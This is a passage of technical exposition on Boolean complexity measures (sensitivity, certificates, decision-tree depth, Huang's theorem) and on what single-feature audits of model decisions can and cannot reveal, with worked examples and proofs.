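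The AND and the third rule have nearest counterfactuals of the same size, but C(f,x) is k for the AND and 1 for the third rule. A small counterfactual is therefore compatible with any certificate size from 1 to k.

A large minimal perturbation does limit how many features a certificate needs. If no group of fewer than m features flips the output, then any n − m + 1 of the n features form a certificate, because the m − 1 left over are too few to flip it. Hence C(f,x) ≤ n − m + 1. This bound is weak when m is small. Suppose an auditor tests every group of up to three among 100 features, in every setting, and nothing flips the output. The auditor has then proved that any 97 features suffice, but still doesn't know whether two would.

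Trained models can lean strongly towards the AND pattern. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features each, using small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. For each prediction they computed one minimal set of features that can change it and one minimal certificate:

| Model | Features that can flip the prediction (mean / median) | Features that suffice for it (mean / median) |
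|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 2.1 / 1 | 19.7 / 15 |
| Tree ensembles | 2.0 / 1 | 9.0 / 8 |

For at least half of the networks' predictions, the minimal set that Ignatiev and colleagues found contained a single feature, while a typical certificate had about 15. The sets are minimal but not necessarily the smallest, so the true values of C(f,x) may be lower. The certificates must also hold for every combination of values of the other features, including combinations that would never occur in real data, which makes them larger.

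Counterfactuals also depend on unstated features. "With a higher income we would have approved you" assumes that everything else stays the same. To measure how many other features must stay the same, Ignatiev and colleagues found a minimal certificate for the *new* prediction after the change. Besides the changed features, it contained a median of 17 others for the networks and 7 for the tree ensembles. If all the features in the certificate stay fixed, the rest can vary without altering the new prediction.

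### A majority vote of 101 features

The measures can differ as much in a majority vote as in the OR, even though every feature in the vote has the same role. Suppose f has 101 features, all of them on, and its output is on when at least 51 features are on.

Switching off one feature leaves 100 on, so s(f,x) = 0. To flip the output, the auditor has to switch off 51 features. Two non-overlapping groups of 51 would need 102 features, so bs(f,x) = 1. Any 51 features held on are a certificate, but 50 are not enough because the other 51 could all be switched off, so C(f,x) = 51. For the fractional value, a weight of 1/51 on every feature gives each group of 51 a total of 1, and the weights add up to 101/51, or about 1.98. Equal weights on all the groups of 51 give a matching lower bound.

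Now suppose that exactly 51 features are on. Switching off any one of them flips the output, and together they form the only minimal certificate, so all four measures are 51. In between, the measures depend on how many features are on:

| Features on | s(f,x) | Size of nearest counterfactual | bs(f,x) | fbs(f,x) | C(f,x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 52 | 0 | 2 | 26 | 26 | 51 |
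| 60 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 51 |
| 75 | 0 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 51 |
| 101 | 0 | 51 | 1 | 1.98 | 51 |

Certificate complexity is 51 in every row, but one extra vote reduces the number of sensitive features from 51 to 0. An auditor who changes one feature at a time would therefore report that every supporting vote was decisive in the first row and none was in the second.

Nisan's bound is exact when all the features are on. The block sensitivity bs(f,x) at that input is 1 and the sensitivity s(f) of the whole function is 51, so their product is 51, which equals the certificate size C(f,x).

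The fractional value in the last row is low because the output is easy to spot-check. Suppose that all 101 features were on, and someone then switched off enough of them to flip the output, which takes at least 51. A checker who looks at two different features at random has a more than 75% chance of finding one that changed. To be certain that the output is still on, the checker needs to see 51 features that are still on. Ben-David and colleagues call the fractional value "randomized certificate complexity" because it reflects how well random checks work.

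### Monotone functions and weighted votes

For majority, the largest values of s, bs and C over all inputs are all 51. These three maxima are equal for every monotone function, a result that Nalli, Polisetty and Sarma (2026), in *On Condensation of Block Sensitivity, Certificate Complexity and the AND (and OR)*, credit to Nisan. The previous section proved that the maxima of s and bs are equal. To include C, suppose that the output is on at x, and let S be a minimal certificate at x.

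1. Every feature in S is on. If S contained a feature that is off, we could drop it, because switching that feature on cannot turn the output off.
2. Switch off every feature outside S, and call the new input y. The output stays on, because S is a certificate.
3. Take any feature i in S. Since S is minimal, the rest of S is not a certificate, so some setting of the features outside it turns the output off. Because f is monotone, switching all of those features off must turn the output off too. But that input is just y with i switched off, so i is sensitive at y.

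Every feature in S is therefore sensitive at y, so S has at most s(f) features. If the output is off at x, the same argument works with on and off swapped. So C(f) ≤ s(f), and since s(f) ≤ bs(f) ≤ C(f), the three are equal.

Monotone functions also make certificates easy to check. When the output is on, a set of "on" features is a certificate if the output stays on after every other feature is switched off, because switching any of them back on cannot turn the output off. This check takes one run of the model.

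This shortcut isn't safe for image classifiers. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, took a photograph that the classifier ResNet50 labels "ladybug" and found a small set of pixels that gives the same label when the rest are masked. Restoring a few more pixels changed the label to a young newt. If "on" means that a pixel is visible, this classifier is not monotone, and the original set is not a certificate even though it passed the masking test.

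The equality can also fail when the function is not monotone. The function from the previous section, which is on when its four features are in sorted order, has exactly two sensitive features at each of its 16 inputs, but the smallest certificate at each input has three features. Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs (2015), in *Sensitivity versus Certificate Complexity of Boolean Functions*, combine copies of this function with an OR to build larger examples of the gap.

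The equality s(f) = bs(f) = C(f) extends to weighted votes, also known as linear models or linear threshold functions. Here feature i has a weight w_i, and the output is on when the weights of the features that are on add up to at least a threshold t. Switching on a feature with a negative weight can turn the output off, so the function may not be monotone. But we can relabel that feature so that "on" means what "off" used to mean. Its weight then becomes |w_i|, and t rises by |w_i|. Relabelling doesn't affect which groups of features flip the output or which sets are certificates, so s, bs and C stay the same. Once no weight is negative, the function is monotone, so the equality holds.

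The measures may or may not agree at a single input. They agree in an example from Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5. The first, fourth and fifth features are on, so the total is 6. Changing the first, third or fourth feature takes the total below 5, while changing the second or fifth raises it. The first, third and fourth features also form the smallest certificate, so changing one feature at a time is enough to find the whole certificate.

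Their other example has 1,000 features. The first has weight 1,000, each of the other 999 has weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. With every feature on, the total is 1,999. The first feature is the only one that flips the output when switched off by itself, so s(f,x) = 1. Flipping the output with the first feature left on requires switching off 750 of the others. Any two such groups overlap, so only one can be counted alongside the first feature, and bs(f,x) = 2. The fractional block sensitivity is about 2.33. But the smallest certificate contains the first feature and 250 others, so C(f,x) = 251. If only the first feature is held on and the rest are set at random, the output stays on with probability above 0.999999, so random sampling would almost never reveal that the other features are needed.

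The model in this example is a plain sum compared with a threshold, with no other interactions between features. With everything on, the sum exceeds the threshold by 749, so changing any one of the 999 small features doesn't flip the output, just as surplus votes hid the individual features in the majority. Since the function is a weighted vote, some other input must have as many sensitive features as the largest certificate complexity at any input, which is 750. One such input has the first feature and 249 others on, one short of the threshold, and switching on any of the remaining 750 features flips the output. An auditor explaining the decision with everything on would not see this by changing one feature at a time from that input.

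## Decision-tree depth: what must be read to reach the decision

A certificate guarantees an output, but finding it can require reading inputs outside it. Under the lender's rule x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4), a steady income and a guarantor are enough for approval. A clerk reading a new file doesn't know that this applicant's security is the guarantor, and may check for a house and savings first.

A decision tree is a procedure that reads one feature at a time and uses the values found so far to choose whether to read another feature, and which one, or to stop and give an output. The tree computes f if it gives the right output on every input. Its depth is the number of features it reads in the worst case. The decision-tree depth of f, written D(f), is the smallest depth of any tree that computes f.

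For the lender's rule, a sensible tree reads the income first and refuses at once if there is none. Otherwise it checks the three securities in turn until it finds one. If it checks for a guarantor last, it reads all four features for an applicant who has an income and only a guarantor. Every other tree for this rule also has to read all four features for some applicant. When a tree stops with a feature unread, the inputs that end there come in pairs that differ only in that feature, so a tree that always stopped early would approve an even number of inputs. The rule approves seven of the 16, so D(f) = 4.

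The features a tree reads on an input form a certificate, because any input with the same values for those features follows the same path. So C(f) ≤ D(f). The path can contain features that the certificate could do without, such as the missing house and savings of the applicant with a guarantor. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that this excess can be arbitrarily large, even in the smallest tree for a function. They also found redundant features in trees from textbooks, trees from several learning programs and trees optimised to be sparse. People often explain a tree's prediction by its path, so the explanation may list conditions that made no difference.

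D(f) describes the function, whatever machinery computes it. A neural network usually takes in all its features at once, even if D(f) is small. "What drives the model" can therefore mean at least three things:

- the features that suffice for this decision, of which there are C(f,x) in the smallest set;
- the features that a procedure must read to reach a decision, which number D(f) in the worst case;
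- the features that matter somewhere, meaning that changing the feature alone flips the output on at least one input.

### Ten documents to prove, 100 to check

In an earlier example, a lender sets ten requirements and accepts any of ten documents as proof of each, so the rule is an AND of ten ORs over 100 features. If the lender approves, a smallest certificate consists of ten documents, one for each requirement. If the lender refuses, it consists of the ten missing documents for one unmet requirement. So C(f) = 10, and since the rule is monotone, s(f) and bs(f) are also 10.

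But D(f) = 100, as Buhrman and de Wolf note for functions of this form. Nalli and colleagues give an argument that works against any tree. Suppose a clerk asks about the documents one at a time, and we make up the applicant's file as we go. We answer "yes" if the document is the last unread one for its requirement, and "no" otherwise. While any document remains unread, every fully read requirement has exactly one document, and every other requirement has none. If all the unread documents are present, the lender must approve. If they are all missing, some requirement has no proof and the lender must refuse. Because both outcomes remain possible until every document is read, the clerk must read all 100.

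The applicant could have settled the matter by pointing to ten documents. For any single file, some tree reads only those ten, but choosing that tree requires knowing the file. D(f) therefore describes procedures that must work for every file, and it has no direct counterpart for a single input. It also measures the worst case. If each document is present with probability one half, a clerk who takes the requirements in turn and moves to the next one after finding a valid document reads about 20 documents on average.

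A depth of 100 is the most that certificates of this size allow. Buhrman and de Wolf report that D(f) is at most the size of the largest certificate needed for an "on" output times the size of the largest needed for an "off" output, here 10 × 10. The reason is that a certificate for "on" and a certificate for "off" must disagree about some feature, or one input could contain both. So a tree can pick any "on" certificate that is still possible and read its features. This reads at least one new feature of every "off" certificate that is still possible. After ten such rounds nothing remains unread in any of them, and the output is certain. (The next section gives upper limits on D in terms of sensitivity.)

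### Seven features out of 70

In the address function, some features determine which other feature counts. Suppose a lender asks six yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant is self-employed, and the answers sort applicants into 2^6 = 64 categories. Each category has its own document, and the lender approves applicants if they have the document for their category. The 6 answers are the address features, and whether the applicant has each of the 64 documents makes up the data features, for 70 features in total.

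A decision tree reads the six answers and then the one document they point to, so seven features are enough to settle any decision, and fewer never are. If a certificate leaves out one answer, it must include the documents of two categories, which again makes seven features, and leaving out more answers makes it larger. The certificate size C(f,x) is therefore 7 at every input, and the tree depth D(f) is also 7. All 70 features still matter for some applicants, because each document decides the outcome for applicants in its category.

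Changing one feature at a time from a single input identifies between one and seven features that flip the output. Adding or removing the document for the applicant's own category always flips it. Changing one of the six answers moves the applicant to a neighbouring category, which flips the output only if the applicant has one of the two categories' documents but not the other. For an applicant with all 64 documents, changing any single answer has no effect, although the decision used all six. Changing two features together reveals the role of the answers, because changing an answer and removing the document for the new category turns approval into refusal.

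Now suppose the auditor changes single features for many applicants and pools the results. If applicants fall into the categories at random, it takes about 300 of them, on average, before every document has flipped an output at least once. The pooled list then contains all 70 features the lender ever uses, but only a tenth of them settled any one application. An audit of one application can't show that the other 63 documents affect any applicant's decision.

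The number of features that matter somewhere can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d − 1 points at which it reads a feature, so at most that many features can matter, or 127 for a depth of 7. Monotone functions can come close to this limit. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (Wellens, 2020) cites a monotone version of the address function, due to Wegener, in which the number of features grows in proportion to 2^D/√D, where D is the function's decision-tree depth.

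### Averages over random inputs

An auditor who pools results can also record how often each feature flips the output. Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, calls a feature pivotal at an input if changing it there flips the output. The influence of feature i, written Inf_i(f), is the probability that i is pivotal at a uniformly random input. In the address function with six address features, each address feature has an influence of 1/2, as Boolean Zoo's *Address* explains, because changing it selects a different, independent data feature, whose value differs from the original's half the time. Each data feature has an influence of 1/64, the chance that the address points to it.

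The influences add up to the average sensitivity, the mean of s(f,x) over all inputs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove this by counting the same flips first by feature, then by input. For the address function, the sum is 6 × 1/2 + 64 × 1/64 = 4.

A low average sensitivity does not show that a few features are enough to determine the output. In the AND of 20 features, a feature is pivotal only if the other 19 are all on, which has probability 1/2^19, so the average sensitivity is 20/2^19, or about 0.00004. But when all 20 features are on, all of them must be read to establish the output, so C(f) = D(f) = 20. The average is low because the output is off for all but one of about a million inputs, and most of those inputs have several features off, so no single change turns the output on. An auditor who tested all 20 single changes at each of 1,000 random inputs would have a 98% chance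 of never seeing the output flip. If the rare output is the one that matters, the auditor has to start from inputs that produce it.

These four functions show how little the measures need to agree:

| Function | C(f) | D(f) | Features read on average | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of ten ORs of ten | 10 | 100 | 20 | 0.19 |
| Address function, 70 features | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Majority of 101 | 51 | 101 | 94 | 8.0 |
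| AND of 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0.00004 |

The average number of features read is never below the average sensitivity. A feature that flips the output alone belongs to every certificate, so the tree has to read it. Nadimpalli, Qiao and Rubinfeld (2025), in *No Price Tags?*, note that the two averages are equal for parity but can be far apart for other functions. (Researchers have also measured average sensitivity in transformers, the networks behind language models, which the section on changing inputs takes up.)

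Some definitions of decision-tree depth allow the tree to be wrong on a small fraction ε of inputs, as in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021). For the AND of 20 binary variables, a tree that reads nothing and always answers "off" is wrong on about one input in a million. If ε is at least that large, the depth falls from 20 to 0.

Influence can also guide the choice of what to read. Nadimpalli and colleagues describe a strategy from earlier work that repeatedly reads the feature with the most influence relative to the effort of reading it, and recalculates the influences after each reading. When all features take equal effort to read, this works perfectly on the address function. It starts with the address features, which have an influence of 1/2 each. Each answer rules out half of the remaining data features and doubles the influence of the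 rest, until the sixth answer leaves one data feature with an influence of 1. Single changes gave a pooled list of 70 features, but by repeating them with the known features held fixed, the auditor finds the seven that determine the decision in this case.

### Shallow trees have an influential feature

For balanced functions, which are on for half of all inputs, a small depth does guarantee that single changes will find something. The result comes from O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*. Write the outputs as 1 and −1. The variance of f is then 4 times the probability of "on" times the probability of "off". It is 1 for a balanced function and close to 0 if one output is rare. For any tree that computes f, let δ_i be the probability that the tree reads feature i on a random input. Then

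Var(f) ≤ Σ_i δ_i · Inf_i(f).

We can check this with the AND of two features. The output is on with probability 1/4, so the variance is 4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/4. The tree always reads x1, and reads x2 only if x1 is on, so δ_1 = 1 and δ_2 = 1/2. Each feature is pivotal when the other is on, so both influences are 1/2. The right side is therefore 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which equals the variance on the left.

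The proof turns one random input into another, one feature at a time:

1. Draw two random inputs x and y independently. Their outputs differ with probability Var(f)/2.
2. Run the tree on x. Let z have x's values on the features that the tree read and y's values everywhere else. The tree takes the same path on z, so f(z) = f(x).
3. In the order in which the tree read them, replace those features' values in z with y's. The last replacement turns z into y. If f(x) and f(y) differ, at least one replacement must have flipped the output.
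4. When feature i's turn comes, the features that led the tree to i already have y's values. The current input is therefore still a uniformly random one. Feature i gets a fresh random value, which differs from the old one half the time, so the output flips with probability Inf_i(f)/2.
5. The expected number of flips is half of Σ_i δ_i · Inf_i(f). It can't be smaller than the probability of at least one flip, which is at least Var(f)/2. Doubling both sides gives the inequality.

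The δ_i add up to the average number of features read, which is at most the tree's depth d. So some feature has an influence of at least Var(f)/d, or 1/d if f is balanced. The best earlier bound was on the order of d/2^d. At depth 20, the earlier bound is about 0.00002 and the new one is 0.05. No such guarantee holds without a limit on depth. O'Donnell and colleagues mention a balanced function by Ben-Or and Linial, an OR of many small ANDs, whose largest influence is only on the order of (log n)/n.

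We can infer from the theorem that a balanced model with a decision tree of depth 10 has at least one feature whose change flips the output on at least a tenth of random inputs. An auditor who knows that such a tree exists, but not what it looks like, can test every single-feature change at 44 random inputs and have a better than 99% chance of seeing that feature flip the output.

The theorem also implies that if f is balanced and no feature has an influence above 1%, every tree for f reads at least 100 features on average. An audit that finds only weak single-feature effects is then evidence that the decision depends on many features. The bound can be loose. In the majority vote of 101 features, each feature has an influence of about 0.08, so the theorem guarantees only that a tree reads at least 12.6 features on average, while the actual average is about 94.

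These results don't guarantee that a single change will flip the output at a given input. The majority of three features is balanced and has a tree of depth 3, so the theorem guarantees that some feature has an influence of at least 1/3, and each in fact has 1/2. Yet when the three features are all on or all off, no single change flips the output. An auditor who tries single changes to explain either of those decisions finds nothing, even though some single change flips the output at each of the other six inputs.

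The theorem also requires the features to vary independently, although each may be on more often than off. Real features are often correlated. Suppose the three features in the majority vote always agree in the data, as three records of the same fact might, so that the only inputs are all on and all off. If these are equally common, the output is still balanced and reading one feature is enough to predict it. But changing one feature never flips the output, however many inputs the auditor samples from the data.

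## How large the gaps can be, and whether the theorems apply to a model

An auditor can measure sensitivity at an input by changing one feature at a time, but usually wants to know how many features are enough to determine the decision, or how many a procedure must read to reach it. For functions defined on every combination of n yes/no features, theorems limit how far those numbers can exceed sensitivity. A trained model often doesn't meet the theorems' conditions.

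### The known gaps

Theorists compare two measures by exponents. Some functions have a certificate complexity of about s³, for example, and no function has one above s⁵. Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem*, collected the best known exponents for a dozen measures. Five of the pairs matter here, with one entry updated:

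| Pair of measures | Exponent that known functions reach | Exponent that no function exceeds | Upper limit if the smaller measure is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bs against s | 2 | 4 | 10,000 |
| C against s | 3 | 5 | 100,000 |
| D against s | 3 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| C against bs | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| D against C | 2 | 2 | 100 |

The AND of ten ORs exactly reaches the limit in the last row, with C = 10 and D = 100. The other exponents in the second column ignore constant factors, so they don't guarantee a function with a sensitivity of 10 and a certificate complexity of 1,000. Rubinstein's function has a block sensitivity of 50 at s = 10. Tal (2016), in *On the Sensitivity Conjecture*, puts the record block sensitivity for large s at about two thirds of s².

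The updated entry is C against s, for which the largest known exponent in 2020 was 2.22. *Unambiguous DNFs and Alon–Saks–Seymour* (Balodis, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) raised it to 3, but its functions fall short of s³ by a factor of about log⁶ n. With logarithms to base 2, that factor is about 86,000 at n = 100. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) removed the factor.

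Both constructions use a list of certificates for "on" such that every "on" input fits exactly one. For example, the paths of a decision tree that end in "on" form such a list. Pabbaraju's function has n² features. Each certificate on its list uses at most order n of them, but the certificates for some "off" outputs need a number proportional to n². Ben-David and colleagues had already shown how to turn such a function into one whose gap, measured against sensitivity, is one power larger.

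The upper limits in the first three rows have not improved since 2020. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, still give s⁴ as the best known limit on fractional block sensitivity, and therefore on block sensitivity. They ask whether Huang's theorem, explained below, also holds for a particular family of functions defined on only some inputs. If it does, the limit falls to the order of s², or roughly 100 instead of 10,000 when s = 10.

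### Huang's theorem

We can write any Boolean function as a polynomial in which no feature is squared, with 1 for on and 0 for off. For example, x1 OR x2 is x1 + x2 − x1x2. The degree of f, written deg(f), is the number of features in the largest product, which is 2 in this example. In the early 1990s Nisan and Szegedy asked whether block sensitivity is always at most some fixed power of sensitivity. For almost 30 years the best upper limits were exponential. Then Huang proved in 2019, in less than two pages, that

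deg(f) ≤ s(f)².

The proof compares f with parity, the function that is on when an odd number of features are on:

1. Choose a largest product in the polynomial, with d = deg(f) features, and hold all other features off. The remaining function of d features still has degree d, and its sensitivity is at most s(f).
2. Mark the inputs on which this function agrees with parity. A function of d features with degree d never agrees with parity on exactly half of the 2^d inputs. So either the marked or the unmarked inputs make up more than half. Call that larger set V.
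3. Call two inputs neighbours if they differ in one feature. Parity always changes between neighbours. If both are in V, then f changes between them too. An input in V with m neighbours in V therefore has m sensitive features.
4. Any set of more than half of the inputs contains one with at least √d neighbours in the set. So s(f) ≥ √d.

Huang contributed step 4. With four features, there are 16 possible inputs. No two of the eight inputs with an even number of features on are neighbours, but any set of nine inputs includes one with at least two neighbours in the set.

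To prove it, give every pair of neighbours a sign, +1 or −1, so that the four signs around any square multiply to −1. Put the signs into a matrix B with one row and one column per input, and zeros elsewhere. Then B² is d times the identity matrix, because two-step walks between different inputs come in pairs with opposite signs and cancel, while the d walks that go out and straight back each contribute 1. So the eigenvalues of B are √d and −√d, each occurring 2^(d−1) times. The vectors v with Bv = √d·v form a space of dimension 2^(d−1). The vectors that are zero outside V form a space of higher dimension, so some nonzero v lies in both spaces. Let x be the input where v has its largest absolute value. The value of v at x, multiplied by √d, is a signed sum of v's values at the neighbours of x in V. None of these is larger in absolute value than the value at x, so x has at least √d neighbours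 in V.

The theorem's bound cannot be improved in general, because the AND of ten ORs has a sensitivity of 10 and a degree of 100, which is the sensitivity squared. A version by Aaronson and colleagues gives a tighter bound when the largest sensitivity at an "on" input differs from the largest at an "off" input. It implies that the degree is at most the product of the two. For the AND of 20 features, this product is 20 × 1 = 20, which is the true degree, whereas squaring the sensitivity gives 400.

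### From degree to certificates and trees

The limits in the table follow from Huang's theorem and three older inequalities:

- bs(f) ≤ deg(f)² ≤ s(f)⁴
- C(f) ≤ bs(f) · s(f) ≤ s(f)⁵
- D(f) ≤ bs(f) · deg(f) ≤ s(f)⁶

*A study of distributional complexity measures for Boolean functions* (2024) lists the first two. For the first, suppose an input has b non-overlapping sensitive blocks, and let p(k) be the average output after changing k of them at random. Then p is a polynomial in k of degree at most deg(f). Its value changes from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, as k goes from 0 to 1, yet it stays between 0 and 1 for every whole number k up to b. A polynomial of low degree can't change that quickly and then stay in such a narrow range for so long, and the degree turns out to be at least √b.

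The second inequality is Nisan's, from the section on certificates. The third is due to Midrijanis. To prove it, we pick a largest product in the polynomial, read all its features, substitute their values, and repeat until the polynomial is constant. Each round reads at most deg(f) features. If we hold everything outside the chosen product at its actual value, no other term can cancel the product, so the output still depends on the product's features, and changing some subset of them flips the output. Each round therefore reads a sensitive block that doesn't overlap the earlier ones, so there are at most bs(f) rounds.

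For small s, an exponential limit that predates Huang's theorem is tighter. Tal reports that Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs proved bs(f) ≤ 2^(s−1) · (s − 1/3). At s = 10 this gives 4,949 instead of 10,000, which also lowers the limits on C and D to 49,490 and 494,900. Huang's theorem gives the smaller limit from s = 12 upwards.

### A tempting argument

Suppose an auditor studies a model with 10,000 yes/no features. At each of 1,000 inputs they change every feature once, and they never find more than three that flip the output. They might then reason as follows:

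1. The model's sensitivity is 3.
2. A certificate needs at most s⁵ features, and 3⁵ = 243.
3. So for any decision, some 243 of the 10,000 features suffice.

This result would be remarkable because a low-compute test of necessity would also guarantee sufficiency. However, applying the theorem to the audit requires an inference that can fail in several places.

### Inputs that nobody tried

In the theorem, s(f) is the largest sensitivity over all 2^10,000 inputs. The auditor measured sensitivity at 1,000 of them. If those were drawn at random, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of inputs from the same source have a sensitivity above 3. But 0.3% of the inputs is still an enormous number, and a single input with a sensitivity above 3 would put s(f) above 3.

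As with the AND of 20 features, sampling can miss very high sensitivity. One example is a function of 100 features that is on when at least 80 of them are on. Changing one feature can flip the output only if exactly 79 or 80 features are on, which happens for about one random input in 490 million.

Probing only inputs near the audited decision doesn't help either. At the input with all 100 features on, no single change flips the output, and the same is true of every input within 19 changes of it. Yet the function's sensitivity, s(f), is 80, and a certificate for the decision needs 80 features.

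The argument requires an upper bound on s(f), but the auditor's estimate is a lower bound because trying more inputs can only raise it.

### Combinations that never occur

The theorems also assume that the function is total, meaning that it is defined on every combination of feature values. Kayal and colleagues note that Huang's theorem fails for some partial functions, which allow only some combinations as inputs. In their definitions, sensitivity counts only changes that lead to another allowed input, and a certificate has to rule out only allowed inputs with the opposite output.

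We can build a partial function for which the tempting argument fails completely. It has n = 1,000 features, and its allowed inputs form a linear code. This means that if we take one allowed input and switch exactly the features that are on in another, the result is also allowed. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a standard result in coding theory, guarantees such a code with 2^500 allowed inputs, any two of which differ in at least 100 features. We then set the output for each allowed input to on or off by tossing a fair coin.

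1. Moving from one allowed input to another changes at least 100 features. No single change leads to an allowed input, so s(f) = 0. And since 1,000 features have room for only ten non-overlapping blocks of 100, bs(f) is at most 10.
2. Hold any m features at their present values. Each held feature at most halves the number of allowed inputs that remain, so at least 2^(500−m) remain.
3. The m features form a certificate only if all the remaining inputs have the same output. If m is 489 or less, at least 2,048 inputs remain. The chance that the other 2,047 coin tosses all match the present output is at most 1/2^2047.
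4. There are 2^500 inputs and at most 2^1000 sets of features to consider for each. The chance that even one of these sets works is therefore below 2^1500/2^2047 = 1/2^547.

So almost every assignment of outputs gives a function whose certificates all have at least 490 features, although no single change at any allowed input flips the output. If the theorems applied, the s⁵ limit on certificate size would be 0, and the limit from C(f) ≤ bs(f)², which doesn't involve sensitivity, would be at most 100. The same steps work for larger n, where certificates need about half of the features while block sensitivity stays at 10 or below.

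The proofs rely on taking a block that flips the output and changing one of its features back. The result is always a valid input for a total function, but it isn't an allowed input in the code, so the proofs fail and a minimal block can be far larger than s(f).

Real inputs have the same kind of restriction as a code with random outputs, though it is less extreme. For example, changing "she" to "he" in a sentence may require changing "her" to "his". An auditor who tests only natural sentences is therefore studying a partial function. Replacing words with blanks in every combination makes the function total, because the model returns an output for each of the 2^n versions. The theorems then apply, but to use them the auditor needs the model to have low sensitivity on all those versions, including the gibberish.

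A model could also fit the code example while having low sensitivity on every input that matters to its users. Suppose it gives the right output on all 2^500 allowed inputs and some output on the other strings of 1,000 features. Its certificates still need at least 490 features. Huang's theorem implies that certificate size is at most the fifth power of the sensitivity, so the sensitivity must be at least 4 somewhere, because 3⁵ is only 243. But all of the sensitive inputs could lie outside the code, and an auditor who uses only realistic data would never test them.

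### Outputs that are not yes or no

*Sensitivity and Hamming graphs* (2025) extends Huang's theorem to features with m possible values and outputs with any number of classes, so having more than two discrete values is not a serious obstacle. If the degree is d, some input has at least √(d/(m − 1)) single-feature changes that alter the output. For yes/no features, m is 2 and the bound is the same as in the original theorem. The guaranteed number of changes falls as m grows. For pixels with 256 values, it is about 16 times smaller than for yes/no features at the same degree.

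The theorems are harder to apply to continuous outputs, such as probabilities and logits. Tal extends the definitions to outputs between 0 and 1. Sensitivity at an input becomes the sum of how far the output moves when each feature is changed alone. Block sensitivity becomes the largest such sum for any set of non-overlapping blocks of features, with each block changed alone. When the output can only be 0 or 1, these definitions match the ordinary ones.

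Tal then constructs functions of n features whose sensitivity is at most of order log n, while their block sensitivity is at least n/log n. Because n/log n grows faster than any fixed power of log n, no polynomial limit like Huang's can hold for such outputs.

One of these functions has 10,240 features in 1,024 groups of ten. A group contributes 0 if none of its features are on and 2/1,024 if one is. Each further feature doubles the group's contribution, so a group with all ten on contributes 1. The output is the sum of all contributions, capped at 1.

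When all features are off, the output is 0, and switching on any single feature raises it by about 0.002. Ten such effects add up to 0.02, but switching on all ten features in any one of the 1,024 groups raises the output to 1. The block sensitivity is therefore at least 1,024, while Tal's proof limits the sensitivity to 60 at every input. An auditor who ranks features by their individual effects would see 10,240 equal, tiny effects and could not identify the groups from them.

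Degree still limits block sensitivity when outputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) cites a theorem that the fractional block sensitivity of such a function is at most π²/4 times the square of its degree. Tal's functions must therefore have degree at least of order √(n/log n). For large enough n, this exceeds the square of their sensitivity, so Huang's inequality, deg(f) ≤ s(f)², fails for them.

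The auditor could turn the output back into yes or no by checking whether it is at least 0.5. The theorems then apply again, but the sensitivity is no longer low. If one feature is on in each of 255 groups and everything else is off, the output is 510/1,024. Switching on any one of the other 9,985 features adds 2/1,024 and brings the output to exactly 0.5, so the yes/no version has a sensitivity of at least 9,985. To guarantee a "no" with everything off, the auditor must hold at least 9,985 features off, because any 256 free features could together reach 0.5. A continuous readout shows each small effect, but it also makes the total look harmless near a threshold where any one of thousands of features can change the answer.

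A more basic problem with logits is that an auditor can choose the unit. Tal points out that dividing any yes/no function by its sensitivity gives a function with a sensitivity of 1. Rubinstein's function has a sensitivity of 10, so dividing its output by 10 leaves a sensitivity of 1 and a block sensitivity of 5. In larger versions scaled the same way, the sensitivity stays at 1 while the block sensitivity grows without limit. A statement that all single-feature effects are small therefore needs a comparison, such as how far the output moves when a whole group of features changes.

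### Limits too large to be useful

Even if a model meets every condition, the limits can exceed the number of features. Reading all n features always settles the output, so a limit on C or D gives new information only when it is below n. The sensitivity has to be very low for that:

| Number of features | Largest s for which s⁵ is below n | Largest s for which s⁶ is below n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
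| 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 9 |

The older exponential limit helps a little. With 1,000 features and a sensitivity of 5, it limits block sensitivity to 74 and the certificate to 370 features. But if an auditor somehow established a sensitivity of 10 for a model that reads 1,000 words, they would learn nothing from any of these limits about how many words suffice.

Better proofs could lower the limits, but not enough for low sensitivity to always mean small certificates. Pabbaraju's functions have a certificate complexity of order s³, so no upper bound that holds for all Boolean functions can be of lower order. A guarantee that few features are enough would have to rest on a more specific property of the model. In a monotone function or a weighted vote, for example, the largest certificate complexity equals the largest sensitivity, though an auditor still needs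 to know the largest sensitivity over all inputs.

### What survives

The inequality bs(f,x) ≤ C(f,x) holds at each input separately, including for partial functions and features with many values, because its proof uses only the altered inputs that the auditor has tried. Finding thirty non-overlapping groups of features that each flip a decision when altered therefore refutes a claim that five features suffice to determine it, provided every altered input is allowed. Failing to find such groups can't confirm the claim, as the code example shows.

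Huang's theorem is also useful in reverse. Suppose an engineer knows from a model's design that some yes/no decision can't be guaranteed by fixing fewer than 10,000 features. Since 6⁵ is only 7,776, the model must have an input at which at least seven single changes flip the output. An auditor who has seen no more than two or three should conclude that they have tested the wrong inputs. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right inputs, and for a partial function the sensitive inputs may not be realistic.

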